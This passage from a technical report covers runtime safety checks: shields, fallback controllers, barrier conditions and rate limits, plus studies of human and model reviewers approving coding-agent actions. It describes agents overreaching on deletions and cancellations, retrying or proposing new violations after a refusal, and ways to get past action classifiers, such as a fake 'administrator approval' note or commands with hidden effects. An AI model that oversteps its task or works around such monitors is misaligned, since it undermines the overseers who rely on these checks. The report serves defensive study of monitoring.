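A check can examine every action correctly and still refuse too late to prevent a violation. For example, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Their method, shielding, puts a validator around a learned policy. The validator overrides an action only if no later action could then rule out a violation, and it allows all other actions, even ones that look odd.

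One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

Suppose the tank holds 2.5 litres, the valve is open, and the learned controller proposes closing it. A second later the tank will still hold at least 1.5 litres, so the action would pass a check of the next state alone. But the valve must then stay closed for two more seconds. If water keeps flowing out at the full rate, the level falls to 0.5 litres and then the tank runs dry. Once the valve has closed, no permitted action can prevent this.

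*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes how software finds such traps by working backwards. The software starts with the states that break the requirement, then repeatedly adds every state from which the surroundings could force the system into one already in the set, whatever the controller does, until there are none left to add. For the tank, the starting state is an empty tank. If the valve must stay closed for one more second, any level up to 1 litre is a trap; for two seconds, up to 2 litres; for three, up to 3 litres. The shield therefore refuses to close the valve at 3 litres or less. The level can rise by up to 2 litres a second, so by the same calculation for overflow, the shield refuses to open the valve at 94 litres or more. Between those levels, the controller may choose freely within the three-second rule.

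Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. A fleet of 10,000 servers, each either up or down, has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible states. But if the requirement is that at least 8,000 stay in service, only the number of working servers matters, and it has 10,001 possible values. A shield needs to model only the features that affect safety, and that model is often far simpler than one good enough to choose the best action.

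A shield that assumes the worst, like the tank's, doesn't work where anything might fail. All the servers that hold a database could break at once, so even doing nothing would count as unsafe. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the system could afterwards keep the chance of a violation, over a set number of steps, below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million, and a server has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the 20 minutes that another takes to reboot. If two servers hold a database, the shield refuses to let one be drained, because the chance that the other fails is above the threshold. If three hold it, the shield allows the drain, because both of the others would have to fail, and the chance of that is 1 in 100 million if failures are independent.

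The shield's risk threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can exceed it. Koenighofer and colleagues give a small example in which taking a risky action once would stay within the limit, but the shield permits it at every step. A shield could keep track of the risks already taken, but these shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

Forbidding all risk can also hurt performance. In one simulation, a drone delivered a package between buildings while wind sometimes pushed it sideways. A shield that allowed no risk sent it on a long detour. Drones whose shields allowed a 3% or 5% risk learned faster and earned more reward than the drone with the zero-risk shield. They also earned more than a drone with no shield.

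Shields can also push a system towards a goal, such as reaching a charging station. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce these goals, known as liveness properties, by raising the probability of actions that make progress towards them. Operators can adjust the strength of the push while the system runs. In the fleet, it could grow as a security update gets older. The method needs a correct map of which states can follow which, and Anand and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot.

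### Switching to a trusted controller

A shield corrects individual actions, whereas runtime assurance replaces the controller. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes runtime assurance as an uncertified high-performance controller, a verified safety controller, and a switch that hands control to the verified one when safety is at risk. The Simplex architecture in control engineering follows this pattern. The verified controller can be inefficient because it runs only occasionally, and engineers can retrain the uncertified one without verifying the whole system again.

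The hard part is timing the switch from the learned controller to the trusted one. Suppose a server room must stay at or below 27 °C. The learned controller saves energy, and the trusted one runs the cooling at full power. Full cooling takes three minutes to have any effect, the room can warm by 0.5 °C a minute until then, and the system checks the temperature once a minute. The room may warm for almost a minute before a check triggers the switch, then for three more, a total of about 2 °C. The system therefore has to switch at 25 °C. If it were set to switch at 26.5 °C, the room could reach 28.5 °C.

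The trusted controller must also be able to keep the system safe from any state in which it takes over. If full cooling cannot stop the room from warming during a heatwave, no switching temperature is low enough, and the fallback needs another measure, such as shutting down some servers.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A barrier condition gives a rule for every step instead of a single switching point. Let $h$ be a number that is positive or zero when the system is safe and negative when it is not. For the server room, $h = 27 - T$, where $T$ is the temperature in degrees. The check allows an action only if

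$$h(\text{next}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(\text{now}),$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At 25 °C the margin $h$ is 2. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the next margin must be at least $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.4 °C in one step. At 26 °C it may rise by 0.2 °C, and at 26.5 °C by 0.1 °C. Even if every step uses its full allowance, the margin after $n$ steps is $2 \times 0.8^n$, which never reaches zero. With $\gamma = 1$ the condition only requires the next temperature to be at most 27 °C, and smaller values make the controller slow down earlier.

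The rule comes from a continuous version that Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use, in which the rate of change of $h$ plus $h$ itself must never be negative. Replacing the rate by the change over a time step of length $\gamma$ gives

$$\frac{h(\text{next}) - h(\text{now})}{\gamma} + h(\text{now}) \ge 0,$$

and rearranging gives the condition above. Yu and colleagues test the condition after the next reading arrives, and use the violations to retrain learned controllers and barriers. A validator has to predict the next reading before it allows the action, so it needs a margin for prediction error. If predictions can be wrong by 0.1 °C, then at 25 °C it should allow a predicted rise of only 0.3 °C.

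The condition helps only if some action always satisfies it, and the simple margin $27 - T$ doesn't ensure that. In the room with slow cooling, the temperature may rise by 0.5 °C in the next minute whatever the controller does. At 26 °C, where the rule permits a rise of only 0.2 °C, every action might fail. A better choice of $h$ is 27 minus the highest temperature the room could reach if full cooling started now. At 25 °C the room could reach 26.5 °C, so the margin is 0.5 °C. Ordering full cooling does not reduce this margin, because the margin already accounts for that warming, so the check can always allow at least one action.

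### What the guarantees depend on

All these guarantees assume that the model of the system is right. If a pressure surge lets 3 litres a second into the tank instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres takes the level to 96, 99 and then 102. The shield will still approve opening the valve, because its model doesn't include the surge. Yu and colleagues say that their method cannot guarantee correctness where nobody has a model.

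The sensors matter as much. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) shows that a sound check may allow an action only if the action would be acceptable in every situation that matches the observation. If a thermometer that reads 25 °C can be wrong by half a degree, the room may be at 25.5 °C, and the permitted rise falls from 0.4 to 0.3 °C. Likewise, if the inventory cannot distinguish a server that holds the last copy of a database from one that holds a spare, a sound check must block draining either. Better observations therefore reduce false blocks without weakening the guarantee. Observations also go out of date, as in Alglave and Cousot's example of a passport application that the user edits after an agent has checked it.

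The requirement itself may be wrong or incomplete. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send something, including obscure ones. Google's storage wipe was a failure of this kind, because its test for an empty machine was outdated.

For a model that judges text, the assumption most likely to fail is that future cases will resemble the examples used to set its threshold, because an attacker can choose cases unlike those examples. Ray took malicious instructions and added a 16-token note about an administrator's prior approval. With the threshold unchanged, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models he tested this way.

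Even with so many conditions, the guarantee is useful because it removes a class of failures for every policy. The tank's shield works the same way whether the learned controller is well trained, badly trained or malicious, so nobody has to verify a neural network to rely on it. Engineers still have to verify a short list of facts, such as the greatest possible inflow, but they can measure and monitor these. The daily cap on transfers would also hold if an agent followed a hostile instruction, provided that every transfer passed through the check.

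That reply is convincing for capacity limits, spending caps and permissions, where the facts are simple and a trusted component can count them. It is weaker where the check and the policy rely on the same sensors, and weakest for requirements that nobody can state exactly. Ramnauth and colleagues built a runtime check for conversational systems used in autism therapy and schools. They do not claim that it gives an absolute guarantee, because software can only estimate the state of a conversation and social norms are hard to define precisely.

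### What to do after a refusal

In Ray's proof, a blocked action has no effect, but in a live system a refusal leaves a server unrepaired or a room without new cooling settings. Designers therefore have to decide what happens instead.

The simplest response to a refusal is to hold the last setting, which often works well for a few minutes but can fail when conditions change. A cooling setting chosen for the night may be far too weak for the morning's workload, so a held setting needs an expiry time. Holding is also ambiguous when an action is half finished. If the validator rejects the reboot of a server that has already been drained, "no change" leaves the server idle, and someone must decide whether to return it to service or send it for repair.

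Designers can avoid that ambiguity by choosing a fallback in advance for each kind of action. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed response, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available. Wang and colleagues' agents on Azure servers substitute default predictions, and the operators of Google's cooling plants could return to their on-site rules. Because a fallback may run only a few times a year, it can break without anyone noticing. Operators can test it by deliberately switching to it at a quiet time.

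Asking a person makes sense when the facts are unclear and the action can wait. The system still needs rules for what to do while it waits and what to do if no answer comes. A ten-minute delay does almost no harm for a doubtful deletion, but it is too long in the server room, where the trusted controller has to take over as soon as the temperature reaches 25 °C.

Stopping altogether suits an agent that edits files or deletes storage, because files don't deteriorate while it waits, but it doesn't suit a drone in flight or a cooling plant. Schneider's remark about the clock applies here too, since the room keeps warming after the controller stops.

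Language-model agents complicate refusals because they usually respond by trying something else. Ray describes two imaginary systems that behave identically until an action is refused, after which one ends its task safely and the other proposes a new violation. Engineers could not tell them apart using any amount of data from unblocked runs, so they have to test an agent with the validator switched on.

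Ray tested checks on a small agent in 949 simulated tasks that contained attacks. Without a check, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict check cut that to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter check blocked 12% of calls, and 30 attacks still succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without the lighter check, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the 22 to changes that the check caused in the agent's later behaviour. If the agent's runs also vary by chance, that may explain some of the 22 instead.

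Explaining refusals made agents comply in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but the explanations could also help an agent, or an attacker who controls it, get around the rule. A validator can reduce that risk by keeping a record of its refusals. In a two-step model that Ray constructed, with the risk of a violation held at 5%, a check that used the full history interfered about half as much as one that applied the same threshold every time. A simple version for the fleet would suspend the model after three refusals for the same server and open a ticket.

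### When the validator itself is down

When a validator crashes, loses its network connection or takes too long to respond, a system that fails open runs actions unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks them all.

For a model that deletes unused storage, failing open is worse than failing closed. If a deletion has to wait an hour for the validator to recover, the operator pays for an extra hour of storage, whereas one wrong deletion could destroy a database. Failing open also lets anyone who can crash or overload the validator bypass the check, which breaks Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked.

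Failing closed is the worse choice when the blocked action would fix the problem. Suppose a data centre loses power, taking down the validator that runs there, and the model proposes sending users' traffic to another site. A system that fails closed blocks the move, and users get errors until an engineer intervenes. If the system had allowed the move and it turned out to be a mistake, operators could have sent the traffic back within minutes.

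The base rate of harmful proposals gives a first estimate of whether to fail open or closed when the validator is down. In the fleet where 20 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful, there are 49 harmless ones for each harmful one. If outages happen at random, failing open is better only when one harmful action does less damage than 49 needless refusals. But the faults that bring down a validator also tend to distort the readings the model relies on, so the share of harmful proposals is probably higher than usual during an outage.

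Many systems can avoid the choice by keeping a second, much simpler check next to the actuator, like the local limits in Google's cooling plants. While the main validator is down, the fleet's actuator could keep accepting traffic changes to sites on a fixed list, accept one drain at a time if at least 9,000 servers are in service, and refuse all deletions. The only data these rules need from the network is a count of working servers, and if that count is missing too, the actuator can refuse drains as well.

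## How reliable are human and model reviewers at approving actions?

Suppose an engineer tells a language-model agent to "cancel my old jobs" on the fleet. The agent lists the running jobs, finds three with names that resemble the engineer's, and proposes to cancel them. A rule can confirm that the jobs exist, that the agent's account may cancel jobs, and that three is below some limit. If the system records who owns each job, a rule can also stop the agent from cancelling other people's jobs. But no rule can determine what the engineer meant by "old", or whether one of the three is a week-long calculation due to finish tonight. Whether a command is correct can depend on the conversation that led to it, so a reviewer has to interpret that conversation.

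The reviewer can be the user, who answers a prompt before each action, or a second model. Several studies from 2026 have measured miss rates and false-block rates for both.

### People approve almost everything

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's March account of auto mode, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they don't approve everything, although people also reject plans because they prefer a different one.

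Surveys give more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse.

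Knowing the risks of AI agents doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was similar, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and the gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long each person had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

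*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of damage that agents did to users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run with automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

People can also set their own rules in advance, when they have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as phoning the airport when nobody had requested a call. Salerno and colleagues report that, across 113 participants, rules that people wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either prompts for each action or review by a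 model. For most rules, participants chose "ask", so they were still prompted to decide, and they then approved most of the overreach.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with a model's. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan. A proposed action goes through up to five steps.

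1. Allowlist. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run immediately, and so do commands that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

2. Project edits. Changes to files inside the project also run without review, on the grounds that version control makes them easy to inspect.

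3. Fast filter. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model. It gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.

4. Reasoned second look. If the filter objects, the same model receives the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Only this second verdict can block the action.

5. Refusal. The agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If no person is available, it ends the process.

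The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because they could mislead the classifier with claims such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool outputs, because hostile instructions usually arrive in files and web pages. A separate check scans those outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text.

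Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool outputs, it can't tell whether an agent that cancels job abc123, which the user never named, looked the number up or made it up. When Anthropic added those messages and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. When it saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given it selected facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work.

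### What the second look gains and loses

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look can only release actions that the filter stopped, so it cannot reduce misses. It released about 95% of the harmless actions it re-examined, but only about 11% of the overreaching ones.

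The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only nine misses among 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. It therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and a classifier may well miss a larger share of those actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a command that overwrites a project's history, but was wrong about whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite history, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval of a similar action as standing permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing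 the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The limit of three refusals gives only partial protection against these misses. As with the judge of outgoing emails, the risk grows with repeated attempts. Three independent attempts, each with a 17% chance of getting through, have a 43% chance of at least one success. Real attempts in one session are probably related, so the true figure could be higher or lower. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong will reach the limit of twenty refusals after about 5,000 reviewed calls on average, which matters for agents that run for days.

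### Why most blocks are mistakes

As in the earlier fleet example, most blocks are mistakes when dangerous calls are rare, even at a false-block rate of 0.4%. With $p$, $m$ and $b$ again standing for the share of dangerous calls, the miss rate and the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)\,b}.$$

Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. The two-stage classifier misses 17% of dangerous calls, so it blocks 8.3 of the 10 on average. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40. This means 8.3 of its roughly 48 blocks are correct, or about one in six. With the fast filter alone, one block in 92 would be correct. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, about two in three of the two-stage classifier's blocks would be correct.

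This is a good reason to send refusals to the agent first. A person who received all 48 would see that five out of six were false alarms and would soon start approving them without checking as well. The agent usually needs only one retry after a false block.

By the same numbers, the second look prevents about 809 false blocks per 10,000 calls and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is worthwhile unless a missed dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. In that case, an operator might prefer to keep the fast filter's block in place until a person has reviewed it.

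Another way to make review more reliable is to send reviewers fewer harmless actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can do little damage, and a second model reviews only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The second model reviewed 720 of them and refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the second model, users would have received 720 approval prompts.

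If all 10 dangerous calls from the example were among 720 such requests, a reviewer with auto mode's error rates would wrongly block about 3 requests instead of 40, and about three-quarters of its blocks would be correct. This holds only if the sandbox stops any harm the reviewer doesn't examine. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, but Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

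### One dangerous prompt, 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August article compares people and the classifier on the same commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but they didn't know on what.

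They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were caught only by auto mode and 6 only by a person, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, so the two reviewers do not make up for each other's weaknesses as well as one might hope.

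Testers showed fatigue within single sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Even the testers' early rate was very low, so repetition explains only part of why they approved dangerous commands.

These figures may not apply to a real operations team, for several reasons. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that scored higher. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a database would have had no consequences for them. An engineer responsible for a live system has more reason to read each command before approving it. The commands were also plainly dangerous, which favors the classifier because its known weakness is judging whether the user consented to an action. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for this test, and a reviewer that refused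 everything would have scored 100%. Even so, more motivated reviewers would have to do several times better than these testers to close the gap between 14% and 89%.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

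In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on the reviewer's judgement.

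Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with hostile instructions in the material they read, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The result is therefore mainly evidence of how well those models resist such instructions, and it shows little about what auto mode adds.

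### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result in April in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling stale jobs or restarting unhealthy services, and varied how precisely each request identified its target. Every test environment contained permitted targets and similar ones that the agent had to leave alone because they belonged to somebody else or to another environment. A fixed policy determined which targets were permitted. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the harmful ones.

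| Task | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting branches of code | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Part of the explanation is that the classifier did not check 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting it. In this test those files stood in for the live system, so changing a file had the same effect as running a command. Many companies similarly manage their servers through files in a code repository. The argument that somebody can inspect an edit later is weaker there, because the change may take effect before anybody looks at it.

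Even among the actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. These requests tested whether it could judge if what the user said authorized acting on a particular target, the same judgement that had caused most of the misses in Anthropic's own sample. The classifier also had less information than the agent, because it did not see tool outputs and so could not check who owned a job.

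The classifier was more cautious when the request concerned a production environment instead of a low-impact one, but its miss rate was still 75%, down from 88%, and its false blocks rose from 9% to 35%. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to how drastic a command looks, and so stops a mass deletion more readily than the precise deletion of one wrong item. The mix of tasks explains part of that pattern. Overall, the agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks out of 128.

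The miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81% can all be right, because a miss rate depends on both the classifier and the set of harmful actions used to test it. The August commands were dangerous no matter who had requested them. The 52 actions in March were accidents from ordinary work, some blatant and some subtle. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against treating their figure as a rate for everyday use. Their test also covers only one agent model and one early version of auto mode, in simulated environments, with a model as judge. A person agreed with that judge on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

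The classifier's miss rate for a given operator depends on how many of the harmful proposals are plainly dangerous and how many are ambiguous. If they are split evenly, and the classifier misses 11% of the plainly dangerous ones and 70% of the ambiguous ones, it will miss about 40% overall. Writing requests more precisely and recording the owner of every job would make some ambiguous cases plainly dangerous, or let a rule decide them.

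### Harm that the command doesn't show

Willison also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The agent follows a project's instructions to fetch some files with a particular package before running the tests. The package is malicious, but nothing in the agent's command looks wrong.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how reviewers handle commands whose harmful effects are hidden. They built 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but in one of them the program that the command starts also destroys a file. With auto mode, using models from other companies as both agent and classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses,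 the software restores the earlier copy. In the same setting, 6.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, and it blocked 2.0% of the safe ones.

Information about an action's effects mattered more than the reviewer's strictness. In a related test, one reviewer received the observed effects of each command, while another only predicted them from the command and the files it mentioned. The second reviewer allowed less harm, 3.9% compared with 7.8%, but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0%. Because it couldn't distinguish harmful commands from their safe twins, it could avoid harm only by blocking most of the safe ones.

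This method needs a system that software can copy and restore, such as a workspace of files. Nobody can undo the reboot of a real server, and a request to a cloud provider takes effect outside the copy. For the fleet, the nearest equivalent is to attach dry-run output to each proposal before the reviewer decides. Both methods would fail if a program behaved well during the test and badly afterwards.

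### Reviewing the conversation instead of the actions

Uber reports much lower error rates for a reviewer with an easier task. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system that protects customer-facing agents by using a model to compare each user's request, and later the agent's reply, with written lists of what that agent should and should not do. Nine out of ten checks take less than a tenth of a second. In production, the rate of wrongly blocked interactions is below 1% and the rate of wrongly allowed ones is below 2%.

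On a benchmark, the rates were higher, at 3.6% for false blocks and 4.7% for misses. The reviewer's accuracy depended mostly on the lists of permitted purposes. It caught 57.3% of requests outside the agent's purpose when given a generic description of the agent, and 93.5% when given a refined list of permitted purposes. With only a list of forbidden purposes, it caught 14.5%, because nobody can list every subject that, for example, a travel agent's software should not discuss.

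These results do not cover the actions this report is about. Pal and colleagues state that the guardrail does not inspect the tool calls an agent makes between the request and the reply. They also exclude hostile instructions in documents the agent reads, compromised components, and attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. In the fleet, such a guardrail could refuse a request for the maintenance agent to write poetry. It would approve the request "fix the slow servers in rack 12" and later a polite summary, but it would not check the drains the agent performs in between.

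Its measurement method is more widely useful. A count of blocks doesn't show how many were correct, so a stronger model judges a sample of interactions without knowing the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree, in case both made the same mistake.

### When a person should still decide

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, after the study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the company still recommended that users review high-stakes production changes themselves.

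The two positions are compatible only if that review differs from the kind the testers gave. An engineer who sees three deletion requests a week, each with a list of the volumes and backups it would remove, has a better chance of catching a dangerous one than a tester at the fiftieth prompt of the day. The behaviour of developers who inspect diffs and the decline over a session offer some indirect support for this. No study here has measured how many dangerous production changes such an engineer would catch.

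Operators can measure their own reviewers' reliability with the method from the August study. Every few weeks, the software could show the reviewer an invented request to delete a database that is still in use, with execution disabled for that request. If reviewers approve one in three of these requests, their miss rate is about a third, and the team can decide which actions shouldn't depend on human review.

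## How do rate limits bound the damage of bad actions?

Rules and reviewers both miss some harmful actions, and software can repeat a missed action thousands of times. A rate limit caps how many actions can run before somebody notices the harm and stops the policy, and it doesn't depend on judging any single action correctly.

### The token bucket

The usual rate limit is a token bucket. The bucket holds at most $b$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens per hour until it is full. Each action uses up one token, and when the bucket is empty, further actions wait. In any period of length $t$, at most

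$$b + rt$$

actions can run, because the bucket had at most $b$ tokens at the start of the period and gained at most $rt$ during it.

A cap on actions per clock hour can allow twice that many within two minutes. If the cap is 100, a policy could run 100 actions at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00. A token bucket with capacity $b = 20$ and refill rate $r = 100$ per hour would allow at most 23 in those two minutes.

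The token bucket also limits the total damage. Let $h$ be the most harm that one action can do, $D$ the detection delay, and $S$ the stopping time, which runs from the alarm to the policy's last action. All of the harmful actions fall within a period of length $D + S$, so

$$\text{total harm} \le h\,\bigl(b + r\,(D + S)\bigr).$$

Suppose the fleet's limiter allows a burst of 20 drains and then 100 per hour. If a fault takes 30 minutes to detect and 6 minutes to stop, it lasts 0.6 hours, and the policy can drain at most $20 + 100 \times 0.6 = 80$ servers in that time. Without a limit, software that issued 50 drains a second would drain all 10,000 servers in 200 seconds, long before the fault was detected.

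The formula also helps engineers decide what to improve. Detecting the fault in 10 minutes instead of 30 would lower the bound from 80 to 46, while halving the burst would lower it only to 70.

### What the limit costs

The limit slows useful work as much as harmful work. If a security patch requires a reboot of every server, the fleet needs $(10{,}000 - 20)/100$, or about 100 hours, to install it, which gives an attacker who knows about the flaw about four days to exploit it. If a bad batch of disks puts 500 servers at risk in one morning, the last of them waits nearly five hours for repair, and longer if the model has just used its tokens on routine reboots. Operators can reduce this extra delay by reserving some tokens for urgent actions.

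Giving each site its own limiter can speed up the patch, but only by raising the bound on damage. Suppose the company has ten sites with 1,000 servers each, and every site gets a burst of 20 and 100 drains per hour. The patch now takes about 10 hours, but a fault in the shared model can drain 80 servers at every site before the stop, or 800 in total. Reducing each site's limit to a burst of 2 and 10 drains per hour restores both the bound of 80 and the 100-hour patch time. One central bucket with the same total limit lets a busy site use tokens that quiet sites don't need, but every site then depends on its connection to that bucket.

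FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticises firms that make the same mistake by relying on several stand-alone control systems without considering them in aggregate. It gives the example of a firm that fails to assess excessive messaging across different ports, the separate connections through which it sends orders.

### Google's central constraint service

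Google has run SRSly, a central service for limits of this kind, since 2009. In their 2018 conference talk *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, Perot and Schulman describe the service and two accidents that show why Google needs it.

In one incident, an engineer tried to erase the disks in a single rack of machines in Google's content delivery network, which keeps copies of content close to users. A bug in the query selected every machine in the network, and the automation erased all their disks. Users' queries slowed down, internal networks became congested, and staff spent two days cleaning up by hand.

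In the other case, a script sent retired switches to be decommissioned. When the data behind it changed, the script began to match all the switches that balanced traffic entering the datacentres. Google was lucky that the decommissioning had not reached the devices themselves, so they kept carrying traffic.

The causes were different, but in both cases the automation performed a legitimate operation on far too many machines. Perot and Schulman conclude that safeguarding the automation is easier than fixing everything that uses it. Before acting, a program sends SRSly a request of the form `Check(Entity, Intent)`. The entity is what the action affects, such as server 4,217, and the intent is the action, such as a reboot. SRSly gathers data, looks up the constraints that apply and evaluates each one. It then answers yes or no, with a reason. If any constraint fails, the answer is no. If all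 of them pass, SRSly approves the request and records the approval, so that later requests count against the same limits.

The constraints come in five kinds:

| Constraint | Example from the talk |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | Decommission at most 1% of a datacentre's load balancers per hour |
| Concurrency limit | Have at most 5% of a datacentre's content-delivery machines rebooting at once |
| Sanity or policy check | Reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it |
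| Health check for one service | Do nothing that affects web search if its on-call engineer was paged recently |
| Automatic braking | Stop upgrading rack switches if recent upgrades broke some |

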